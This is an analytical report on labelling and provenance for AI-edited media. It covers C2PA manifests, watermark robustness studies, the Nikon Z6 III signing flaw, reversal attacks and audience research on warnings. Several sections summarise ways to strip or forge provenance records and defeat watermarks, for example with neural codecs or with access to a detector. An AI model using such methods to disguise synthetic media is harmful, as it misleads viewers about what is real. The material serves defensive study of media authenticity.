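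The latest platform changes rely partly on software that guesses whether a post is AI-made and partly on creators' honesty. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported in November that X is testing automatic detection and tagging of posts that may be AI-made. In December Instagram put more of the responsibility for labelling on creators (Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), but someone who deliberately hides an edit will ignore such a rule.

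Sound has been studied less than pictures. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube began labelling such music in October. YouTube also marks automatically dubbed videos in their descriptions. But none of the four upload tests included a sound recording on its own, and Rijsbosch and colleagues judged posts by their pictures alone, so nobody has measured what happens to the provenance record of a replaced word in a podcast.

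### The odds for one logged edit

The September audit allows a rough estimate for video. Suppose the broadcaster edits the mayor's interview with AI, the editing program logs the edit in a C2PA manifest, and the broadcaster posts the file to one of the four platforms. Five of the audit's test videos carried a manifest that the researchers could verify. The table shows how many of the five each platform labelled, then multiplies that share by the proportion of AI labels that viewers of real posts could see without opening a description.

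| Platform | Test videos labelled | Labels visible at once | Estimated chance of a visible notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 5 of 5 | 60% | 60% |
| TikTok | 4 of 5 | 100% | 80% |
| X | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |
| YouTube | 3 of 5 | 82% | 49% |

The average is 62%. With only five videos per platform, one more or one fewer label would change a platform's figure by up to 20 points, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of somewhat more than half.

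The estimate also holds only if the manifest is still in the file when the broadcaster uploads it. If r is the share of files that still have their manifest at that point, the chance of a visible notice is r × 62%. No broadcaster has published its value of r. If half the files keep their manifest, the chance is 31%, and if one in ten does, it is 6%. Given how many newsroom systems still lack support, the lower figure seems closer to present practice for video.

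A more doubtful assumption is that platforms treat a partly edited recording like a wholly generated one. The C2PA standard uses a different AI marker for each, so a platform that checks only for the generated-media marker would miss the edited interview. No upload test has covered this case, but anyone with an editing program that signs its files could easily test it by uploading a genuine clip with one resynthesised word.

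Some edits would go unlabeled even if every system worked. Deleting the mayor's "not" does the most damage to the mayor's meaning, but the cut carries no AI marker to trigger a label, so viewers have almost no chance of seeing a notice.

When a notice appears, it is usually general, such as "AI info" on Instagram or "Made with AI" on X. On phones, TikTok's label opens an explanation that can distinguish "AI-modified" from "AI-generated" media. Viewers who read "AI-modified" would at least learn that the mayor really gave the interview, but not which word had changed. If a viewer saved the clip and posted it again, the new copy would probably not include any of the broadcaster's manifest.

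### What a missing record shows

IPTC, which supports the C2PA standard, hopes the absence of C2PA metadata will eventually be enough to suggest that content "might not be trustworthy". A missing signature on a banknote or contract is a warning because nearly all genuine ones are signed. Genuine recordings are a long way from having C2PA metadata that consistently.

The best available count comes from Uravation, a Japanese company that runs an online checker for AI images. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports that 5.8% of 31,734 checks involved an image with C2PA data, while 87.3% found no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People probably upload pictures they already suspect, so the figure doesn't describe images in general. It also covers only stills, and the share for genuine video is very likely lower because few cameras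 can sign it.

At that level, a missing record is only weak evidence that a clip was altered. Suppose 1% of the clips a viewer comes across are materially altered and none of those has a record, which makes a missing record as strong a sign of alteration as it can be. The chance that a clip without a record is altered then depends on what share of genuine clips have one.

| Genuine clips that carry a record | Chance that a clip without one is altered |
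|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% |

If 5% of genuine clips have provenance records, a missing record raises the viewer's estimate that a clip is fake from 1% to 1.1%, which is no reason to doubt the clip. Even if 95% of genuine clips had records, five out of six clips without one would still be genuine.

The relevant figure is the share of genuine clips that still have a provenance record when they reach the viewer. If a platform strips the records from every file, none of its genuine clips has one, however many cameras sign footage at capture. All older footage would also fail a test that required a record, including the recording of Donald Trump's January 2021 speech that exposed the *Panorama* splice.

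Treating missing provenance data as suspicious would do most harm to people such as a witness with an old phone, or someone who removed identifying details because filming was dangerous. Young and colleagues list the discrediting of legitimate media without provenance as a risk the industry should work to reduce. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) takes the sounder position that missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved.

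A provenance record is still valuable when it is there. In Uravation's figures, the checker, judging by appearance, placed only 39.9% of the images whose metadata recorded the use of generative AI in its "highly likely" range. The metadata identified the rest, which looked convincing enough to pass.

A missing signature can count as evidence against a video only when the publisher signs everything and the viewer gets the file by a route that preserves records. If a video on France Télévisions' own site was presented as its daily news but had no signature, a reporter would have good reason to ask the broadcaster why. If the same video appeared unsigned on Instagram, the reporter would not have that reason, because Instagram may have removed the record.

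## Can provenance be removed or forged on purpose?

Many provenance records disappear by accident when a platform or an editing program processes the file, but people can also remove or falsify them deliberately. Suppose a broadcaster uses AI to repair the mayor's mispronunciation of "clinic", logs the repair in a signed manifest and adds a watermark that leads to a stored copy of that manifest. The table shows what someone checking the clip would find after each kind of attack.

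| Attack | What the check shows |
|---|---|
| Deleting the manifest | No record in the file, though the watermark may still lead to the stored copy |
| Weakening the watermark | No route to the stored copy |
| Attaching a false record | A signed history that omits the repair or misdescribes it |
| Reversal attack | An AI label on a genuine recording, or a camera's record on a synthetic one |

In their Microsoft report, Young and colleagues also consider attacks on the checking service. Someone could overload the service just before releasing a false clip, so that viewers could not check the clip as it spread.

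Deleting a manifest is easy, because the sound and picture play just as well without it. Forging one is much harder, because any change to a signed manifest breaks the signature. A forger needs a key that checkers trust, or a trusted device or program that will sign something false. How hard that is to get depends on how well the signer protects the key and controls what gets signed.

A watermark is part of the sound or picture, so it survives most copying and conversion. But a capable attacker can remove it, and anyone who works out the method can add it to material that should not have it.

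### Tests of speech watermarks

In recent tests, researchers set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked recordings. A detection rate near 1% therefore means the mark is effectively gone.

In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025), O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues tested five watermarks on 200 five-second clips of clean speech. After MP3 or Opus compression, the detectors found four of the five watermarks in every clip. Neural denoisers, which clean up noisy speech, cut detection to 4% or less for all five. Four neural codecs built to compress speech very heavily cut detection to 7% or less for four of the watermarks and to between 2% and 44% for the fifth.

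This processing did little harm to the sound. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave the clips from those four codecs 4.59 to 4.79 out of 5, slightly above the 4.54 for the MP3 copies. The denoisers damaged the voice more. Their output scored 0.63 to 0.81 for similarity to the original speaker, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.87 for MP3.

An editor could also erase a watermark accidentally. One of the four codecs belongs to a published speech-editing model, so replacing a single word could remove the broadcaster's watermark from the whole interview if the codec rebuilds the file. Changing the playback speed, which podcasters do routinely, cut detection to 27% or less for three of the five watermarks.

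*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested a possible remedy on 1,000 recordings. The new watermark was trained partly on speech rebuilt by two neural codecs, to push the mark into parts of the signal that codecs keep. The table compares it with two established watermarks.

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | New watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
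| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| Any one of the four most damaging codecs | 0.9% to 2.2% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 62.6% to 83.6% |
| Three neural codecs in a row | 1.8% | 0.1% | 21.9% |

The training made the new watermark much harder to erase with a codec. Two of the four codecs tested were also used in the training, and on the other two the watermark scored 62.6% and 77.2%. In an echoing room it did far worse than the other two watermarks, but the training did not cause that, since the same model without it scored only 12.7% there. In a listening test with 26 people, none of the three watermarks made recordings reliably worse than unmarked ones. That test measured only the effect of adding the mark, not of later processing.

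Results also depend heavily on the test set-up. After processing clips with codecs from the same family, O'Reilly and colleagues detected WavMark in none of them, while Juvela detected it in 99%. Juvela's test assumed that the detector knew where each one-second stretch of the mark began, which may explain part of the gap.

Detecting a mark is also easier than reading its message. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes a watermark called DeltaMark. After four passes through a neural codec, a detector still found DeltaMark in 89.3% of recordings, compared with 11.2% for AudioSeal. However, it recovered DeltaMark's full message from only 24.6%. The message contains the number a broadcaster needs to find the stored manifest, so without it a checker learns only that somebody marked the recording.

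Building the mark into the speech as a model generates it may work better. *DuraMark* (2026) describes a system that hides the mark in the timing of synthetic speech, and detection stayed above 95% under every kind of processing tested. Listeners rated the marked speech 4.04 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.35 for human speech, though some of that gap may come from the synthetic voice rather than the mark. This approach cannot mark the mayor's genuine words, and a single generated word like "clinic" is probably too short to hold a mark in its timing.

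### Tests of video watermarks

*VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four video watermarks. The detectors made almost no errors on untouched files. The watermarks survived blurring and dropped frames, but compression was a common weakness.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured that weakness in *COVER* by compressing 500 short AI-generated clips with ordinary formats at several strengths. The table gives the share of marked clips that a checker still accepted after compression with H.264, a widely used format. The last column shows how closely the marked picture matched its source before compression, in decibels, where higher is closer.

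| Watermark | Light compression | Medium | Strong | Match with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 100% | 64% | 1% | 30.6 |
| COVER | 98% | 86% | 32% | 28.3 |
| VideoShield | 100% | 100% | 92% | 34.0 |

VideoShield did best, but it can mark only videos that its own generator makes, so it cannot mark a filmed interview. COVER, Cao and colleagues' own system, can mark existing footage, with some loss of picture quality. Cao and colleagues describe the strongest settings as the worst realistic case. They did not test deliberate attacks, so these figures are an upper limit on how well the marks would resist them.

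Cropping can also defeat a video watermark. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) describes a mark that holds a digital signature. The standard version survived moderate compression, resizing and a change of frame rate on all three test clips, but it did not survive cropping, which people do to turn a wide news clip into a vertical one for a phone.

An attacker who can use the detector has a large advantage. Jiang and colleagues tested three watermarks against attackers who had a full copy of the detector. These attackers could remove and forge all three without visibly damaging the video, and forging took smaller changes to the video than removing. Attackers who could only submit videos to the detector and see the results could still remove marks after enough attempts, though forging them was harder.

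Watermark owners therefore have a reason to keep detectors private, even though viewers need public ones. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 Google had put its SynthID watermark into more than ten billion images and video frames and offered its checking service to trusted testers. Google has since invited the public to check files through Gemini. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public.

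### False records

The simplest way to falsify a provenance record is to leave something out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, a 2026 paper, compares two manifests for AI-generated pictures. One lists the AI origin, while the other lists an edit in a photo program and omits the field that would show AI was used. Both have valid signatures, because the C2PA specification does not require anyone to disclose that AI made a picture.

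The researchers issued the certificates used in the demonstration themselves. A checker that consults the C2PA Trust List should report such a signer as unknown, so a deceiver would need an approved program that allowed the omission. The omission could still be very effective for a silent edit, because the mayor's manifest could truthfully record that somebody edited the soundtrack on 3 June without mentioning that software generated a word. If the generator had left its own watermark in the sound, a checker that read both the manifest and the watermark could detect the conflict.

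Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata that has no signature. Young and colleagues give the example of changing the date on a genuine picture of a current event so that the event seems old. They recommend that provenance-checking tools ignore unsigned metadata when showing results to the public.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures to the C2PA standard, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken.

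Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode could include a picture from a camera without the signing feature, and that the Z6 III would then certify the result. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that Horshack did not have to break the cryptography. The camera applied a real signature to a picture it should not have certified. Horshack later got it to sign a wholly AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

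Nikon suspended the service, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud. Later in September, Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued and told users that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too, because the flaw had existed since the launch and there was no earlier period whose signatures Nikon could have left valid.

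Revoking a certificate works only if checking tools look for revocations. The available tools did not do this by default, so they kept accepting the pug picture. When Horshack forced a tool to check, it rejected the picture, and he asked the developers of one tool to make that check the default. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified pictures. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could.

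A false manifest is more serious for viewers than a missing one because it gives them a specific reason to believe something untrue about the clip. A missing manifest leaves them knowing no more than before.

### Why devices are the weak point

Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary device working offline cannot produce a high-confidence record. The owner of a personal computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, whereas the company that runs a signing service in a data centre controls the machines and has good reason to protect them. Hardware can stop an attacker from copying the signing key, but is much less effective at stopping an unauthorised program from using the key. Phones are easier to secure because they can report whether somebody has tampered with their software.

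The report's main remedy is a secure enclave, a protected part of the device that holds the key and runs the signing code. Nikon's flaw shows that this would not be enough alone, because a well-protected key can still sign a picture that the camera did not take but treats as its own. Young and colleagues argue that designers must also secure the route by which material reaches the enclave. Apple attempts this with reference images that the camera sensor itself signs.

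Requiring people to sign online would avoid many of these problems, but it would exclude witnesses in places with no connection or where going online is dangerous. Young and colleagues instead propose that checking tools consider the security levels C2PA now sets for certificates.

### How Microsoft compared the methods

For their comparison, Young and colleagues assumed the best conditions, where a company makes and signs a file online, adds a watermark, computes a fingerprint and links both to a stored manifest. The table sorts their 60 combinations of results by the state of the manifest. Twenty of the combinations gave high confidence.

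| Manifest in the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and matches the recording | 16 | 16 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |
| Present but does not match | 22 | 2 |

The four successes in which the file had no matching manifest relied on the watermark. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence. The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so 20 successes out of 60 is not a success rate.

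These results are why the report favours a signed manifest linked to a watermark. The manifest holds the full history and lets a checker confirm that the file is unchanged, but anyone can delete it. A watermark is harder to delete, but it holds little information and cannot confirm that the file is unchanged. If somebody strips the manifest, a checker can use the linked watermark to recover it.

Suppose 10% of copies keep their manifest and 90% keep a readable watermark. If the two losses were independent, 91% of copies would keep at least one (1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91). *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* warns that signals that seem independent can fail together when software regenerates the material. A deliberate attacker would choose that kind of processing, so the 91% applies only to ordinary copying. Even with ordinary copying, a recompressed copy would not match its manifest exactly.

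Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, to defeat all three methods, and they consider a permanent mark technically infeasible. Malicious material from open models will not carry these marks.

They see detection software as a last resort, and they point out that the better a detector becomes, the more people trust it, so its remaining mistakes do more damage.

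### Making a genuine clip look synthetic

A reversal attack can work without any false statement. In Young and colleagues' example, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that AI modified part of the picture. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified, and viewers mistake a real photograph for a fake.

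The same could happen to the mayor's interview. Suppose documents show a year later that the clinic did close to save money, and the mayor wants to disown the televised denial. A supporter downloads the clip, uses AI to remove a smudge from the wall behind the mayor, leaves the face, voice and words unchanged, and posts the result. The platform reads the tool's accurate record of the edit and labels the clip "Made with AI". The mayor's office then cites the label as evidence that the interview never happened.

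The edit is immaterial, but the label misleads viewers about the part of the clip that matters. Showing where the edit is, as Young and colleagues recommend, would undo much of the damage, because viewers would learn that AI had changed a patch of wall and not the sound. The broadcaster's signed original would help even more, because anyone could compare the two. The report regards a signature on the original as the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real recording is fake.

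An attacker could also forge provenance by stripping the marks from a synthetic picture and signing it with a certificate stolen from a device, so that it seems to come from a camera. A checker can reject it only if someone has reported the theft and the checker looks for revoked certificates.

The first kind of reversal can happen to honest publishers without an attacker. If a broadcaster removes the smudge and logs the edit, the recording may get the same "Made with AI" label, which gives the broadcaster a reason to stop logging harmless edits.

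### Does stripping make disclosure rules pointless?

Disclosure rules can work even though anyone can delete a manifest, because a publisher can also disclose an edit in other ways. It can put a caption on the picture, have the presenter mention the change and publish the original on its own site. If somebody strips the manifest from a copy, viewers of that copy lose information, but the publisher has still told its own audience.

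A publisher that wants to deceive has no reason to attach a provenance manifest. Morgan Neville meant the synthetic lines in *Roadrunner* to pass unnoticed, and he would not have told viewers about them even under a metadata standard that nobody could strip.

The argument is weaker when a tool adds the record automatically, because a deceiver who uses a commercial generator may disclose the edit by accident. It then matters whether the record is easy to remove. Experts can defeat watermarks, but watermarks are still useful here because many deceivers are careless. For example, a supplement seller who posts videos straight from a generator may never think about a hidden mark.

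Stripping also matters when a third party reposts an edit that the first publisher had disclosed, as happened with the satirical video of Donald Trump asleep. A notice inside the picture or soundtrack is safer because removing it takes some deliberate effort.

A rule could treat deliberately removing an AI record as a breach in its own right. A publisher that deletes an accurate record before posting a clip can hardly claim it forgot to disclose the edit. Proving that the deletion was deliberate would be difficult, though, because platforms and newsroom systems delete many records by accident. An investigator would need the file as it left the editing program, or the AI company's log, to show that the record existed and that the publisher removed it.

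## What does a disclosure do to the audience?

A disclosure that reaches the viewer works only if the viewer stops believing whatever the edit falsely suggested and still believes the rest. In experiments, labels and warnings have only partly corrected false beliefs, and they have often reduced belief in true information. Most of these experiments used text or wholly AI-generated pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about edited recordings. The few that used altered footage or photographs deserve the most weight here.

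### Warnings and what viewers still believe

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor playing a local official called John Carter. In the one-minute video, which looks like secret filming in a bar, Carter admits taking a bribe. The deepfake version uses the same script but swaps the actor's face for another man's. In a control version, slot machine noise covers the incriminating words.

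Before watching the video, some viewers read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and the rest read nothing. A later experiment used genuine and wholly AI-generated versions of a video in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating a burger. The table gives the share of viewers who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

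| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe confession, face swapped | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribe confession, genuine | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Burger confession, AI-generated | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Burger confession, genuine | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

The specific warning removed about half of the face-swapped video's influence, measured against the 10% of viewers who judged Carter guilty from the control version. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining influence. In a first experiment with 175 people, 52 of the 75 viewers who saw the warning agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to call Carter guilty.

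Each figure in the table comes from a small group of 34 to 60 viewers. Carter is also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that this may have affected the answers. Someone taking part in a made-up story may assume the confession is there to tell them what happened, much as film audiences accept what they see on screen. The warning also left viewers to guess what was false. Only the face had changed, and viewers might have thought the words were still good evidence.

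Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a warning that told viewers the content was likely to be false. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a wholly synthetic video in which a witness names a local politician as the driver. The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above the ratings from people who had seen no video. The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, so a small label in a social media feed would probably have less effect.

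They suggest that a correction leaves a gap in the viewer's account of the event. If viewers learn that the politician wasn't driving but not who was, they fall back on the original story. This is a reason to publish the original words of an edited interview along with the notice, so that viewers know what was actually said.

A disclosure may also correct what viewers believe more easily than how they feel about the person shown. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* (2026) describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to think that deepfakes of politicians were real but did not undo the harm to the politicians' reputations. That harm largely faded within a week, at least for people who saw no more such videos. If edit E, which makes the mayor sound angry, works the same way, a viewer could accept that software produced the anger and still like the mayor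 less.

### Edited pictures and false memories

An edit can also change what people remember of something they saw. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 photographs, let them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. One group saw the same photographs again. The others saw versions that the researchers had edited with AI, turned into five-second AI videos, or both. The edits affected 12 of the photographs, for example by removing melting ice, adding a military vehicle, or changing a woman's expression. All the participants then answered questions about the first set.

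| Second set | False memories, out of 12 | Compared with the unedited photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 2.3 | |
| AI videos of the unedited photographs | 2.8 | 1.25 times |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 1.67 times |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 2.05 times |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the edited versions clearly produced more errors. People who saw videos of the edited photographs were also about 19% more confident in their false memories.

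The label "AI-enhanced image" on the edited pictures did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but the researchers showed nobody the same pictures without it. The label also didn't identify which details had changed, so viewers who didn't know that the ice had gone had no reason to hold on to their memory of it. This danger applies to people who witnessed an event and later watch an altered recording of it, such as a resident who walked past the open clinic. Someone who never saw the original has no memory to distort, but forms a false belief.

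Studies of more thorough fakes suggest the same. Researchers at University College Cork showed nearly 440 people deepfaked film clips, which altered the recollection of about half of them, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a study in which 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented political event after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better-made deepfake from a paid service. Those items were entirely synthetic, and the people who read the text had no genuine recording to confuse it with.

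### Trust in accurate news

A label that lowers belief in false claims is useful only if it doesn't also affect true ones, and in several experiments it did. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with photographs or AI-generated pictures. Labels on the AI pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims, but also more hesitant about the true ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint reporting two experiments with 11,044 respondents, found that labels on political news posts lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were accurate.

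Both studies used pictures that AI had made from scratch. In an interview with one repaired word, the mayor really did speak, but viewers can't tell that from a label such as "Made with AI". *More Human or More AI* (2026) notes that readers who see "AI-generated" on a headline assume no human had any part in it. A viewer who reads the mayor's label the same way would reject a genuine denial because of half a second of synthetic speech.

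Studies of text disagree about how much a label matters. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label credited AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. This is less reassuring for recordings, because an argument about paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, but a clip of the mayor is worth little unless the mayor said those words.

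The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels on science posts made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. The effect on misinformation conflicts with the findings of Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose labels reduced belief in false claims, and one experiment of that size is not enough to overturn them.

The effect on the outlet seems to depend more on what readers believe about the picture than on the label. For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site. The article came with either an agency photograph or a closely matching AI picture, and with or without a credit or label. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group signed up for the site's newsletter, so neither the AI picture nor its label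 made a measurable difference on average.

People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was the real photograph. When the real photograph had no credit, 47% of those who saw it took it for AI, and 43% still did when the photographer was credited.

Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the picture drive demand for the outlet. That is plausible, but they could not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about the picture after people had decided whether to take the newsletter. Readers who already distrusted the site may have been more likely both to refuse the newsletter and to call the picture fake. Either way, a publisher that uses only genuine photographs can still lose readers who suspect AI, and a small credit line does little to prevent this.

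### What a missing label suggests

If some altered items carry a label, viewers may take the rest to be genuine. *Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures generated or visibly altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the events had happened.

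Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the pictures that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical labelled picture would rate at about the 39th percentile of the unlabelled group. The perceived authenticity of the pictures without labels rose by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic.

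The gain in perceived authenticity is desirable for genuine photographs but not for unlabelled fakes. In the earlier audit of real posts, platforms had labelled 14 of 43 deepfakes. If the German figures applied there, the 14 labels would lower perceived authenticity by a total of 3.8 standard deviations, and the 29 unlabelled deepfakes would gain a total of 1.6, offsetting about two-fifths of the benefit of labelling. This estimate is rough because the size of the gain probably depends on how many labels people see.

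AI labels could benefit edits made without AI the most. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that once labels were in use, people became more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made pictures. The *Panorama* splice and edit F, which cuts the mayor's "not", are the equivalent in recorded speech. Neither would get an AI label, so viewers who had learned to look for one might trust such clips more than before.

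### Wording and placement

In the largest test of wording, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025, *Labeling AI-generated media online*) showed 7,579 Americans one misleading AI-generated picture each, usually with a label. In their first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. People seem to take "manipulated" as an accusation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study by Epstein's team in which participants understood "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them, but took "AI generated" as a description of how the item was made. A broadcaster that repaired the word "clinic" with the mayor's consent would have good reason to avoid "manipulated".

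The second experiment compared two neutral descriptions:

| Description in the label | Belief in the claim | Credibility of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| "Edited or digitally altered" | −0.12 | −0.24 |

The figures are average effects in standard deviations, and the differences between the two rows are small enough to be chance. Adding that the picture could mislead people made the total effect on belief larger, at −0.34 with the AI wording and −0.28 with the editing wording. Respondents found the AI wording more helpful for understanding how the picture was made, unsurprisingly, since AI had made all of these pictures from scratch and "edited" was less accurate. For a real interview with AI edits, "edited" would be the accurate word, but this experiment could not show whether it would protect belief in the untouched part.

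A notice can also be too general. Clark and Lewandowsky's reminder that deepfakes exist made viewers less willing to rely on a video, even when it was genuine, but no more likely to think it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against such warnings. A programme that opened with "some material may have been altered using AI" would invite viewers to doubt everything in it.

Their specific warning identified the video but not the edit within it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) observes that researchers know much less about notices that point to the altered part of a picture. The hints from news writing are mixed. *More Human or More AI* recommends telling readers how, when and where AI was used, but *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which detailed disclosures lowered trust and subscriptions, although readers said they preferred detail and checked sources more often. Those disclosures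 also covered human oversight, accountability and the outlet's principles. A short notice such as "AI repaired the word 'clinic'; everything else is as recorded" may avoid the drawbacks of a long one and keep people from assuming that AI did everything. A simple test could compare it with "Made with AI" on the same clip.

A label works only if people notice it. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' respondents said they missed the banner under the picture, even though they saw only one post. People could miss the EU's label icons too.

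A visual notice does not reach people who cannot see the screen. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite interviews by Ide's team in which visually impaired people struggled to use visual cues about AI content, partly because of inconsistent design. Podcast listeners have a similar problem while they drive or cook.

The experiments by Spearing and colleagues offer indirect evidence that audiences can take in and use a spoken notice. In the second experiment, a voiceover with subtitles introduced the synthetic witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, and the second introduction lowered ratings of the politician's guilt. But the voiceover described the witness's character, the AI warning itself was written, and the subtitles make it impossible to separate the effect of hearing the introduction from the effect of reading it. For audio, the case for a spoken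 notice rests mainly on the fact that listeners may never see a written one.

### Disclosing now or being found out later

A publisher can lose trust by disclosing an edit, and can lose more if it says nothing and somebody else exposes the edit. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Changing the wording of the disclosure or making it compulsory did not prevent the loss. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. The experiments concerned AI use in general, such as at work, so the gap between disclosure and exposure may differ for a broadcaster's edited interview.

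The comparison does not by itself make honesty the best policy for a publisher that cares only about its reputation. Call the trust lost by disclosing d, the trust lost through exposure e, and the chance of exposure q. Silence costs less on average whenever

q × e < d

If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, staying silent does less damage on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance is probably far lower for one resynthesised word in an interview that nobody else recorded.

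If each silent edit has a 2% chance of being exposed, a publisher that makes 50 has a 64% chance that at least one will come out. That one may do more harm than the formula allows, because it casts doubt on the other 49, as Kensington Palace's altered family photograph did on earlier royal pictures. Audiences might penalize disclosure less as they get used to it, though it is unclear whether the penalty will fade, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

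Even so, a publisher that is confident of hiding its edits has little fear of getting caught. The stronger reason to disclose a material edit is the duty to the audience, which applies however likely the edit is to be discovered. The penalty for disclosure also gives publishers a reason to avoid generating speech. A newsroom that subtitles the mayor's garbled "clinic" has no AI edit to disclose, so it faces neither that penalty nor the one for getting caught.

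### Calling a genuine recording fake

When people know that recordings can be altered, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it was altered. Researchers call the benefit of such a lie the *liar's dividend*. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about real political scandals and then an invented response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won more support than apologising or staying silent, but in one experiment fact-checking eliminated the gain.

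*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reported that people found politicians less believable when they called a video a deepfake than when they denied a written report. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) has since found that politicians can discredit genuine audiovisual evidence by calling it fake. Convincing fakes became far more common between the two publications, which may explain the different results, but differences in the scandals and audiences may also have mattered.

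A false warning from someone other than the accused can have a similar effect. When Clark and Lewandowsky put their specific warning on the two genuine confessions, far fewer viewers relied on the bribe video, though the smaller drop for the burger video could have been chance. Viewers are also somewhat inclined to believe such a warning. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people recognised only 64% of real clips as real.

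These experiments tested unsupported claims and false warnings, but a real edit gives such a claim some support. Someone who knew of the *Panorama* splice, for example, might readily believe Donald Trump's false claim that the BBC had also used AI. An undisclosed edit gives the most support, because its discovery shows that the broadcaster both alters recordings and hides it.

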